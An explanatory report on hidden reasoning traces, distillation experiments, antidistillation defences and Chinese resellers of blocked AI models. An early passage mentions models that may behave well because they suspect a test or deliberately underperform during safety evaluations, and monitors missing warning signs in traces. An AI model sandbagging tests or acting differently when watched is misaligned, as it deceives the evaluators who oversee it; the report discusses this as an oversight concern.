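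An independent researcher with an ordinary account can still test a model's behaviour, for example by giving it a chance to cheat and seeing whether it does. But she can't easily tell whether a model that behaved well did so because it suspected a test, which its reasoning might reveal. She also can't check whether a developer's monitors miss warning signs in the trace. Developers can fairly reply that they can't publish raw traces for every researcher without also making them available to distillers.

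Giving a few trusted evaluators special access avoids much of this conflict. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December that it would share proprietary models, data and ideas with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Their joint research includes how to monitor a model's reasoning. A government institute is unlikely to pass a million traces to a competitor, so Google can give it far more than it gives a paying customer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent testing of the model's potential for misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and manipulation. Outside testers can do some of that work from answers alone, but they would need the raw reasoning to judge whether the model was deliberately underperforming during the tests.

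Since this kind of access is possible, the need to prevent distillation justifies withholding traces only from people the developer can't identify or trust. But the developer decides whom to trust, how much to show them and, often, what they may publish. Researchers it doesn't choose have to study the raw reasoning of open-weight models instead, and can't be sure their findings apply to Claude, GPT or Gemini.

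## What a student model loses without the trace

The argument that distillers lose a lot when developers hide traces has three premises: a student learns more from a teacher's reasoning traces than from its answers alone, it learns much less from summaries than from full traces, and a distiller can't cheaply rebuild the missing reasoning. Experiments since early 2025 support the first premise, at least in mathematics. They cast doubt on the other two, especially when the student is learning to be an agent, a model that carries out long tasks using software tools.

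### What a thousand traces taught

In January 2025, before Google began hiding Gemini's reasoning, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) tested how few traces a student model needs. The researchers collected Gemini's traces for 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and picked 1,000 that were hard, varied and cleanly formatted. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on those 1,000. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

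The student solved 8 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school exam, before training and 15 afterwards. Gemini solved 18, and o1 had solved 74%. Making the student think for longer, a technique separate from distillation, raised its score to 17.

Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces reached a correct answer, so the student can't have improved mainly by copying right answers. It seems to have learned how to approach a problem. Training on all 59,000 traces gave no substantial further gain, so a developer that relies on secrecy has to stop even small leaks. However, the researchers needed the larger collection to select their 1,000 examples.

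DeepSeek did the same thing on a larger scale, training small models on the outputs of its own model, R1. The 32-billion-parameter version used 800,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues give its score on the AIME as 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, they give 94.3% for the student and 97.3% for R1.

These students show that traces teach a great deal. They don't show how much the same students would have learned from the answers alone.

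### Answers, summaries and full traces

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) made that comparison in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. They used R1 as the teacher because its traces are public, and drew on 10,000 questions about mathematics, science, programming and logic. The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An "answer" here is the whole visible reply, which can include a short worked solution. They also trained students on reasoning that another model had reconstructed. They tested every student on MATH-500 and on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage each student got right.

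| Training material | MATH-500, Qwen | MATH-500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Answers and full traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |
| Answers and reconstructed traces | 71.8 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 24.2 |

Full traces beat answers alone in every column, by between 6.6 and 22.1 points. Training on answers alone made Qwen worse. Qwen already did well on MATH-500, which Zhang and colleagues suspect its makers had optimised it for, so full traces added only a point there. The advantage was also smaller on a coding test, where full traces raised Qwen's score from 28.9% to 33.2% but lowered Llama's from 13.1% to 9.8%.

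Training on summaries as well as answers raised scores by only 1 to 2.4 points over training on answers alone, which is roughly what a developer would hope for when it replaces traces with summaries. But when the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, adding the summaries from its API lowered Qwen's score on JEEBench from 27.6% to 1.6%. A drop that large seems more likely to come from Qwen no longer giving answers in the expected form than from lost knowledge of physics, so it is only weak evidence that summaries contain nothing worth learning.

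Agent work gave a very different result. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on records of a teacher completing long tasks. Some students saw only the teacher's actions, such as the commands it ran. Others also saw either a short summary of the reasoning behind each action or the full reasoning. The teachers were Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which returns only summaries of its reasoning. AppWorld tests whether an agent can operate everyday apps for a user, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can fix real software bugs. The table shows the percentage of tasks each student completed.

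| Teacher, student size and test | Before training | Actions | Actions and summaries | Actions and full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion, AppWorld | 7.3 | 17.9 | 34.5 | 29.2 |
| Qwen, 4 billion, SWE-bench | 2.7 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, AppWorld | 11.5 | 25.4 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, SWE-bench | 5.8 | 14.3 | 21.7 | 21.1 |
| Luna, 4 billion, AppWorld | 7.3 | 35.1 | 48.2 | hidden |
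| Luna, 4 billion, SWE-bench | 2.7 | 18.0 | 27.8 | hidden |
| Luna, 32 billion, AppWorld | 11.5 | 44.4 | 59.1 | hidden |
| Luna, 32 billion, SWE-bench | 5.8 | 27.8 | 35.2 | hidden |

Students trained on summaries did at least as well as students trained on full traces. Their lead was statistically significant only for the smaller student on SWE-bench, so the safest reading is that the summaries were about as good. Students also learned more from Luna with its reasoning hidden than from Qwen, a weaker teacher, with its reasoning fully visible. This comparison is fair on AppWorld, where both teachers supplied 270 records. It is less even on SWE-bench, where Luna supplied 2,970 successful attempts, Qwen supplied only 250 attempts of any kind, and the researchers trained each of Luna's students only once.

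The length of the reasoning may explain much of the difference from mathematics. R1's traces in Zhang and colleagues' experiment averaged about 6,100 tokens, and a summary has to leave out most of that. On AppWorld, the Qwen teacher averaged only 124 tokens before each action, and the summaries ran to 26. The smaller student's AppWorld score also fell from 48.2% to 33.9% when the researchers arranged the same summaries from Luna differently in the training data. Earlier experiments may therefore have understated the value of summaries by using them badly.

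Kopiczko and colleagues used only the visible replies and summaries that OpenAI's API returns to any customer, and did not try to recover any hidden reasoning. Encrypting the traces more securely would therefore not have affected their results.

### Rebuilding the missing reasoning

A distiller who has a question and its answer can get another model to write reasoning that connects them. This reasoning doesn't have to match what the teacher model wrote, as long as a student model can learn from it.

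In the experiment with R1, reconstructed traces brought Qwen to 36.3% on JEEBench, closing well over half of the gap between its scores with summaries and with full traces. The reconstruction relied on R1's summaries and a much weaker reasoning model than R1. Without the summaries, Qwen reached only 29.7%. A developer that stops returning summaries would therefore make reconstruction less effective, but its honest customers would lose the only reasoning they can read.

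Zhang and colleagues paid only $173.28 for 10,000 exchanges with GPT-5.4 mini. At that rate, a million would cost about $17,000, plus the distiller's own computing. Using more exchanges also raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, from 67.0% with 5,000 to 80.8% with 15,000.

The results with GPT-5.4 mini are less impressive than they first appear. Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench when trained on reconstructions modelled on R1's traces, but it scored the same when trained on R1's own traces, which are freely available. R1 was about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so there was little to gain from the closed model. When the researchers relied on the weaker reasoning model instead, Qwen scored 31.6%. That is far better than the 19.7% it got from the weaker model's own traces, but only about three points above its score before any training. The experiment shows that reconstruction can extract something from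 a closed model, but not that a distiller gains much over using a good open-weight model.

Later work has improved the reconstructions. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples. When trained on DeepSeek's answers, the student scored 57.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with reconstructed traces and 49.3% with DeepSeek's real traces. Across four teachers and three tests of mathematics and science, reconstructed traces beat the real ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. For GPT-5.6 Luna, whose real traces were unavailable, reconstructed traces beat answers alone by 8.9 points on GSM8K and 6.4 on MATH-500.

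A very small student model may learn more from imitation reasoning than from real traces because the imitation takes a direct route to the answer, while real traces contain dead ends and changes of mind. However, the student in this study was weak enough to complicate the comparison. It initially scored 0.2% on a multiple-choice science test, far below random guessing, so part of its improvement must have come from learning to give an answer at all. Each score also comes from a single run.

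How much a student learns from reconstructed traces depends heavily on how they are reconstructed. When Shen and colleagues applied their own version of the method from *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* to DeepSeek's answers, the student scored 28.5% on GSM8K, barely above the 27.2% it scored before training. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) found the earlier method even less useful for coding. It reports that a 9-billion-parameter student scored 68.3% on one coding test after training on *TraceForge*'s reconstructed traces, and 64.6% after training on the reasoning of Anthropic's Fable 5. But Wang was promoting a service that sells such traces and ran each comparison only once, and the score of the student trained on Fable 5's reasoning had swung between 33.5% and 66.5% during training. That reasoning came from a public dataset, which may have contained only summaries, since Anthropic's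 API doesn't return raw traces.

Reconstruction also works outside mathematics and code. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025), partly from ByteDance, worked backwards from good pieces of writing to 20,000 traces that could have produced them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these traces competed with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, leading closed models of the previous year. For agent work, Kopiczko and colleagues had a model explain the Qwen teacher's actions without access to the teacher's reasoning. Trained on these explanations, the smaller student scored 29.0% on AppWorld, closing about two thirds of the gap between training on actions alone and training with real summaries.

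So a distiller can rebuild useful reasoning cheaply for a small student. It is much less certain that this would help a large Chinese laboratory, because none of the students in these reconstruction experiments had more than 9 billion parameters. A laboratory with a strong model of its own already has plenty of ordinary reasoning to train on, but it lacks reasoning for problems that its model can't solve. A weaker model that tries to reconstruct this reasoning may produce steps that sound plausible but are wrong. The real traces are probably most valuable on the hardest problems, but nobody has published a comparison of real and reconstructed traces on those problems.

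### Traces altered to spoil training

Some researchers have tried to show customers a trace while making it useless to a distiller. The best-known attempt, *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), changes how the teacher chooses words as it writes. Among the possible next tokens, the teacher favours those that would make a student worse at, say, mathematics if the student trained on them, provided they are still reasonable continuations of the text.

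The developer doesn't know which student the distiller will use, so it tests the tokens on a stand-in called the proxy. Running a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. The researchers instead calculate, once, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's parameters would most increase its errors on the task. They then keep a second copy of the proxy, shifted slightly in that direction, and compare the two copies as the teacher writes:

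$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p_{\phi+\varepsilon g}(v \mid c) - \log p_{\phi}(v \mid c)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $c$ is the text so far and $v$ is a candidate for the next token. The proxy's parameters are $\phi$, the harmful direction is $g$, and $\varepsilon$ is a very small number. If the damaged copy finds a token more likely than the normal copy does, $\hat\Delta(v)$ is positive, and training on that token would push the proxy towards the damaged state. For very small steps this comparison gives the same ranking as the slow method, because both measure how far the same two directions of change agree. The teacher then picks its next token with probability

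$$q(v \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid c)}{T} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(v)\right)$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose $T$ is 1 and the teacher would normally choose between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is −0.5 for the first word and 0.5 for the second, the probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64, and the teacher now favours the word that does a student more harm.

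In the test, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and the student belonged to a different family from the proxy. Distillation on the traces could make the student less accurate than before, while the teacher still scored 70%. Making the teacher's choices more random did the same harm only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

But a score of 70% is still a heavy loss for the teacher, and the traces became hard to read. At a milder setting, where the teacher scored 82.0%, its explanation of a problem about saving for a wallet was clear apart from a few slips. At a setting where it scored 70.8%, it filled its trace for a question about a painter's earnings with the word "fiber" and remarks about a computing protocol, then gave the correct answer of $1,200. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that traces could also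 switch to another language in reply to an English question. Traces like these would be almost useless to a customer who wanted to check the model's work. The paper also notes that running the proxy adds computation to every reply.

Later defences try to keep the trace readable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats the problem as a contest in which the student learns as much as it can from the traces, and the developer chooses traces that leave even this student with large errors. To avoid obvious damage, the method concentrates its changes on the few sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) changes the trace only after the model has produced its answer, because earlier changes can make the answer wrong.

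*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to rewrite traces so that people can still follow them but student models learn less from them. The method removes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which tell a reader little but have a large influence on training because they are hard for a student model to predict. It also moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that support it. People often read mathematics in this order, with the theorem before the proof, but a student that learns to write this way has to state each conclusion before working it out.

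After training on about 17,000 rewritten traces, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 46.9% on the AIME, compared with 54.2% after training on the originals. A 14-billion-parameter student's score fell further, from 43.8% to 25.8%. In a survey with 31 responses, most people found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and clearly more informative than summaries, so rewriting serves honest customers better than summarising. Rewriting added only about 4% to the computing cost. However, the larger student still seems to have gained most of the benefit of distillation, since *s1* reports a score of 26.7% for a closely related model before any training on traces.

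Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, report much greater harm. They set out the developer's aim as two conditions:

$$A(S_{\text{original}}) - A(S_{\text{rewritten}}) > \delta$$
$$A(T_{\text{original}}) - A(T_{\text{rewritten}}) \le \epsilon$$

$A$ stands for accuracy, $S$ for the student and $T$ for the teacher. Rewriting the traces should lower the student's accuracy by more than a large margin $\delta$ and the teacher's by no more than a small margin $\epsilon$. A second language model rewrote the traces, following instructions the researchers had refined by trial and error on proxy students. Student accuracy fell below 20% on both GSM8K and a set of competition problems, a reduction of up to 61.3%. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training made the student perform even worse.

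The teacher's accuracy rose by about 22% on the competition problems because the rewriting model corrected its mistakes. The teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was far larger. A developer protecting its best model may not see the same gain, because it has no stronger model to do the rewriting and a weaker one might introduce errors. The students were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and Ma and colleagues tested mainly supervised fine-tuning.

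The same technique can mark a student instead of harming it. The researchers planted a secret association in 10% of the traces and checked whether students had picked it up. With five test questions, they identified an 8-billion-parameter student every time and never flagged a model that hadn't trained on the traces, but they identified one 3-billion-parameter student only 55% of the time. Marking could help a developer prove a breach of contract, though it wouldn't prevent distillation.

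All these defences leave the final answer correct, because customers need it. A distiller can therefore discard the altered trace and reconstruct another from the answer, as Zhang and colleagues point out. At best, an altered trace protects a developer about as well as a hidden one. It does give customers something to read, though not exactly what the model wrote. That may not matter to someone following a mathematical argument, but someone trying to find out why an agent deleted the wrong folder needs the original.

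### Code, actions and verdicts

A developer can't withhold everything a student model could learn from. A customer who pays for a program has to receive it, including the structure and error handling the model chose. An agent's actions also have to be readable, because the customer's own software usually carries them out. When Claude asks a coding tool to open a file, the request has to name the file, and the customer's computer then holds both the request and the result.

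The visible answer to a mathematics problem may be a few lines after thousands of hidden tokens. An agent reveals much more of its work through its actions. In the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna took an average of about 17 steps per task, and each step showed what a strong model did in a particular situation. Training on those actions without any of the reasoning raised the larger student's completion rate on AppWorld tasks from 11.5% to 44.4%. The student still reasoned before acting, but in its own words. The researchers suggest that models with good reasoning often fail at long tasks because they execute them badly. If so, examples of good actions supply most of what those models lack.

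Hiding the reasoning probably still weakened these student models somewhat. Students trained on the Qwen teacher's full traces beat those trained on its actions alone in three of the four comparisons, by 2.4 to 11.3 points. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same comparison for Luna. Even so, the more developers sell their models as agents, the more of the valuable behaviour they have to show customers.

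A student trained by reinforcement learning writes its own reasoning, so it can still learn from the teacher's verdicts when the traces are hidden. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes methods that derive feedback from a closed teacher's text while the student practises. This feedback responds to the student's latest attempts, which a fixed collection of the teacher's answers can't do.

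Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a student without using the teacher as a judge. They trained a separate model to tell the student's replies from those of the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and rewarded the student when its replies passed for the teacher's. A 14-billion-parameter student became comparable to GPT-5-Chat in an automatic evaluation. That evaluation measured chat quality, not the ability to solve hard problems, so it doesn't show that the student could match its teacher at reasoning.

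Imitating actions can also prepare a student for reinforcement learning. The small student completed 7% of its AppWorld tasks before it copied Luna's actions and 35% afterwards, which would give it almost five times as many successes to learn from. For programming, automatic tests can supply the rewards without the teacher. Verdicts from a strong model are more useful where no such test exists, as with a research report or the design of a large program. Lambert's doubts about the cost and noise of grading with the strongest models apply here, but a distiller can use a cheaper model or ask for fewer grades. A developer could also forbid its model to grade other models' work, but many honest customers use one model to check another's code, and their requests look much like a distiller's.

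## Resellers that sell blocked models in China

Distillers in China need access to a blocked model to collect its answers and actions for training, and resellers sell that access. Chinese developers call these resellers transfer stations. Programmers, academics, students and small companies also use them to get Claude or GPT for ordinary work.

### What makes a seller a reseller

A reseller sells access to its own accounts with an American developer. The customer sends requests to the reseller's server abroad, which forwards them to the developer, so the developer sees only the reseller. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

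People who use Claude through a VPN also hide their location, but each has their own account, which Anthropic can judge by its history and close without affecting anyone else. The WIRED article *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people in China can generally keep ChatGPT accounts this way, while Anthropic has been more aggressive about banning accounts it suspects. It describes transfer stations as a newer trade that aims to give start-ups and other professional users steadier access.

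Lawful aggregators such as OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one API, also act as intermediaries between customers and developers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit done at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. The audit counted a service as a "shadow API" if it served restricted regions, sold access on its own credentials and did not disclose where it sent requests. It excluded OpenRouter because OpenRouter discloses its routing.

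A Chinese company's own foreign subsidiary isn't a reseller either. Ant's internal network connected its staff to corporate Claude accounts, but Ant was not selling access to outsiders. Anthropic's ownership rule covers such a subsidiary because the account holder and the users belong to the same group. The rule is much less useful against a reseller, whose owner may be a private individual with no connection to the customers.

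### Suppliers, account pools and shops

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the trade. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, published the study in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May. She describes a chain of businesses, most of which never deal with each other directly.

Account suppliers register or acquire accounts in bulk, helped by sellers of foreign phone numbers, payment cards and identities. Transfer station operators spread their customers' requests across these accounts and replace the ones that developers ban. Their customers include programmers, companies that use the models internally, app makers, and retail sellers, who buy access wholesale and repackage it for individuals on shopping sites such as Taobao. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), an article on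 the blog of the security company Vectoral, also describes account pools, which are businesses that combine dozens or hundreds of accounts and sell their joint capacity to transfer stations. Many operators run both an account pool and a transfer station.

Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so banning one operator does little to the rest. Suppose Anthropic identifies a transfer station and bans all 300 of its accounts. The operator loses whatever it had prepaid, up to $60,000 if each account had just bought a $200 monthly plan. But the account suppliers still have stock, and the customers can switch to another transfer station the same day. According to Qian, the supply chain can set up a new proxy within hours. The software is easy to get, because most transfer stations use free programs, which Willison (2026) notes are legitimate products for managing a pool of accounts.

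Individual resellers don't last as long as the market. Of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified in late 2025, four had closed by the time they finished their paper. Closing a large account pool would also disrupt every transfer station that depends on it, although some stations spread the risk across suppliers. One reseller in the CISPA study used more than 54. Some pools also get their access from coding tools and other apps built on the models, so Anthropic can't cut off the supply by checking only its own accounts.

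Resellers operate fairly openly, advertising on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, Lawfare, November 2026) describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants sell access to American models. This detail comes from The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, which attributes it to one occupant, who counted six resellers among roughly 30 tenants. It shows that resellers can work from an ordinary office, but it doesn't establish the size of the market.

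Chinese law doesn't permit the trade. AI services must register and pass a security assessment, and most transfer stations do neither. Qian says the authorities seldom punish small stations and that the risk grows with the size of the business. This may help explain why there are so many small sellers. One of the resellers in the CISPA study belonged to a laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university.

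### Why blocked tokens cost less

If a regional block works, resellers should charge more than the official price. Suppose a reseller buys tokens from Anthropic for $1, spends 10 cents on foreign accounts and servers, and expects to lose another 10 cents of prepaid credit to bans. It would have to charge at least $1.20 to break even.

Qian found that transfer stations usually charge 1 yuan, or about 15 US cents, for tokens officially priced at $1. This discount of about 85% is within the 70% to 90% range she gives for the market. Lenhard tracked 49 resellers and found even lower prices, with median discounts of 94% to 98% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about 2 cents on the dollar.

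A business that paid the official price couldn't survive on this. Qian reports that people in the trade describe its income as "one fish, three meals": resellers mark up access they obtained cheaply, substitute models and inflate token counts, and sell customers' recorded exchanges.

The cheap access comes partly from subscriptions. Anthropic sells a Max plan for a flat $200 a month, and a heavy user can get far more than $200 worth of tokens from it at API prices. A reseller can therefore divide one plan among several customers and charge each of them by the token. At 15 cents on the dollar, the amount of official-price usage it must sell to recover the cost of the plan is:

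$$\frac{200}{0.15} \approx 1{,}333 \text{ dollars}$$

If the plan supplies $3,000 worth of tokens before it expires, the reseller collects $450 and makes a profit of $250. If Anthropic bans the account after $1,000 worth, the reseller collects $150 and loses $50. How quickly Anthropic bans accounts therefore matters at least as much as how many it bans.

Resellers also collect the free credit that Anthropic gives to new API accounts. Qian puts it at $5 per account, which would sell for only 75 cents, so collecting it is profitable only if each account costs less than that to create. If the reseller has to pay a stranger even a dollar to pass an identity check, it loses money. But a dollar adds very little to the cost of a $200 subscription, so identity checks are a good defence against the abuse of free credit but a weak one against shared plans.

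Other supply comes from unused quota and from discounts meant for companies or universities. Resellers can also get tokens for almost nothing by paying with a stolen card or by reversing the payment after using the tokens. The card's owner, the bank or the developer then bears the loss. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from stolen cards.

Substitution lowers the cost further. Suppose genuine tokens cost the reseller 20 cents per dollar of official usage, which is too much to sell at 15, and a cheap open-weight model costs 3 cents for the same amount of text. If the reseller secretly sends 40% of requests to the cheap model, its average cost in cents becomes:

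$$0.60 \times 20 + 0.40 \times 3 = 13.2$$

A reseller can make a profit at a price that seems impossibly low. It can also report more tokens than the customer used. A customer who pays 15 cents on the dollar but is billed for twice the tokens they used is effectively paying 30 cents. Some overuse is accidental. Developers charge much less for rereading a conversation that their servers have recently processed, and a reseller that keeps switching accounts loses this discount.

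The low price is evidence that the barriers raise a reseller's costs by less than shared plans, fraud and substitution lower them. It doesn't show that the block has no effect. The same methods are profitable where there is no block, and Wu and colleagues, whose tests appear below, found ten services that sold to customers in the United States at a discount. A fair measure of the block would compare the price of genuine, equally reliable resold access in China with its price in a country that Anthropic serves, but nobody seems to have made that comparison.

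The price of a whole account gives a better idea of the block's cost. In *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, a ChinaTalk investigation from December 2026, the journalist Francis Cheng found a shop that rented out Max accounts for $180 a month, plus a one-time $20 fee for an identity check. The first month therefore cost $200, about the official price. But if Anthropic bans a rented account after ten days on average, a full month of access takes three rentals and costs $540, even without the fees for new checks. Xiaopai Liu, who runs an AI image company, told Cheng he had lost nearly 20 Claude accounts to bans. He had added three Gemini accounts and might spend the money on Gemini if he lost another Claude account.

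Because resellers charge so little, a blocked distiller could pay less than it would with direct access. A collection of exchanges that costs $100,000 from Anthropic would cost about $15,000 from a typical transfer station, provided the answers really came from Claude and the reseller could supply that many.

### Recorded exchanges as a product

A reseller's server handles the full text of every request and answer, so the operator can keep a copy. Records from coding agents are especially valuable because they contain real problems, the model's actions, the results, and often some sign of whether the programmer accepted the work. Several Chinese developers said that resellers offer access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the records rather than the markup.

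Qian could not verify this. She says it remains unknown whether operators systematically collect and sell the records, and to whom. Her firmest evidence is that several datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning were circulating on Hugging Face with no clear source. They could have come from a reseller or from an ordinary customer. Later in the same article she writes that users' data "demonstrably" reaches buyers, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* (2026), a summary of her study, presents the sale of records as fact but warns that the study relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

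Lenhard quotes an anonymous member of a Chinese forum who called distillation a multi-billion-yuan business and said big players earn hundreds of thousands a day. The person named no companies and gave no evidence in the quoted posts, so the posts are good evidence only of what people in the trade believe.

The claim is at least economically plausible. Suppose a coding exchange uses tokens worth 10 cents at the official price, and the reseller loses 5 cents per dollar of that price. It then loses $5,000 on a million exchanges. It could recover the loss by selling the records of those exchanges for half a cent each, and it could sell the same records again to another buyer.

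Hidden reasoning makes these records less valuable, but not worthless. Anthropic's API no longer returns raw traces, so a reseller can't capture them just by copying its traffic. It can still record the answers, the agent's actions and any summaries. In the experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, student models learned a lot from these same kinds of material.

When a distiller uses customers' exchanges instead of planning its own, it doesn't choose the questions, so it may get thousands of requests to fix ordinary websites and very few on the skill its model lacks. But the requests are varied and come from people doing real work, which would be expensive to imitate. Anthropic would also find the collection hard to detect, because the traffic is ordinary work by many different people.

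For the same reason, a developer that finds a large network of resold accounts hasn't necessarily found an extraction campaign. Qian criticises Anthropic and the White House for saying that Chinese laboratories designed proxy networks for distillation, although a much larger market already served other customers. A laboratory could also use that market.

### What the audits found

Someone who buys Claude from a reseller can't easily tell whether Claude wrote the answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that the customer usually sees only text and perhaps a few technical details. The reseller also controls the label that identifies the model. If the reseller substitutes another model only some of the time, a few test questions may not reveal the substitution.

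Qian and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* both cite the CISPA audit as evidence of model substitution, and both repeat its most striking result. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, Google's own service scored 83.82% and the resold version about 37.00%. The result is real, but it probably isn't a case of substitution.

Zhang and colleagues identified 17 resellers but tested only three. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each, for 24 combinations in total, but no Claude models. The medical result concerns one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did about equally badly at all three resellers. The researchers checked which model was answering by comparing its replies to a set of questions with the typical replies of known models, a method called fingerprinting. The replies matched Gemini 2.5 Flash.

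The researchers suspect that the resellers used the real model but switched off or sharply limited its reasoning to save money. This would explain why the fingerprint matched Gemini's while the answers to medical questions were so much worse. The three resellers' scores were nearly identical, which suggests a common cause such as a shared supplier or setting.

Other results give better evidence of substitution. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the fingerprint indicated a model other than the one being sold. The model one reseller sold as GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and did much worse than the real GPT-4o mini at hard mathematics. The fingerprinting method was right 96% of the time when the researchers tested it on models they had set up themselves.

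Some of the matches are hard to believe, though. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model with 9 billion parameters, yet it scored only 2 to 8 points below the official score on the 2025 AIME. A model that small should have done far worse. The resellers may have used a stronger model that wasn't on the researchers' list, or the method may have been wrong.

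The three resellers also weren't the very cheap kind that Qian describes. They charged between 71% and 109% of the official price for GPT-5, and one charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The audit therefore can't show how often a transfer station that charges 15% of the official price substitutes models. Across the 24 combinations, a higher price did not predict better answers.

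In a newer test that included Claude, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *What the Middleman Delivers*) bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 resellers, half of them cheaper than the official service. They asked questions that the real models usually answer correctly and weaker models often miss. Seven of the ten cheaper resellers differed noticeably from the official service on at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. With so few resellers, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Six resellers also differed when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.

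In the worst case, a reseller's Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official one answered all of them correctly. This doesn't prove that the reseller substituted another model, because instructions that a reseller adds could also lower the real model's score. In an early trial, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an instruction about refusing. The services had English websites and took credit cards or PayPal, so they may not be typical of the Chinese market.

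Wu and colleagues found better evidence of inflated usage. For the same question, the official service counted 36 input tokens and three resellers counted about 4,400. The resellers might have sent hidden instructions to the model along with the question, or they might have reported tokens that were never sent. The researchers could compare the count with the bill at only one of the resellers with large surpluses, and that reseller charged for the extra tokens.

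### Whether substitution spoils the data for distillers

A distiller that pays for Claude but gets answers from a small Qwen model has wasted its money, since it could have run Qwen itself. If it doesn't notice the substitution, it also trains its student to imitate the weaker model, including its mistakes, because supervised fine-tuning treats every stored answer as correct.

The damage depends on whether the distiller can check the answers. Suppose it buys 100,000 programming exchanges and the reseller secretly uses a weaker model for a quarter of them. Claude solves 80% of the tasks and the weaker model solves 40%. The distiller runs automatic tests and keeps only the programs that work:

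$$75{,}000 \times 0.80 + 25{,}000 \times 0.40 = 70{,}000$$

The distiller would have kept 80,000 programs if every answer had come from Claude, so it has lost an eighth of its useful data. The remaining programs all pass the tests, and the weaker model's share has fallen from 25% to about 14%. At 15 cents on the dollar, the distiller can afford to buy more answers to make up the loss. The loss is worse on the hardest tasks, where the weaker model nearly always fails and the distiller most needs a strong teacher.

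No automatic test can check research reports, legal advice or conversation in the same way, so the distiller would have to grade the answers with another model or accept that some are poor. Distillation can work even with some poor data. In the *s1* experiment, barely half of the 1,000 traces reached a correct answer, and the student model still improved a great deal.

A large buyer can also test its supplier. Wu and colleagues simulated resellers that mixed real answers with substitutes, and compared 125 answers from each with official ones. When a much weaker model such as Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers, their test caught it every time. When the substitute was GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, the test caught it in only 4% of simulations if it supplied a quarter of the answers and 78% if it supplied half. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the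 researchers chose the questions using the same substitute models. But a substitute that is hard to tell from the real model probably does less harm to a model trained on its answers.

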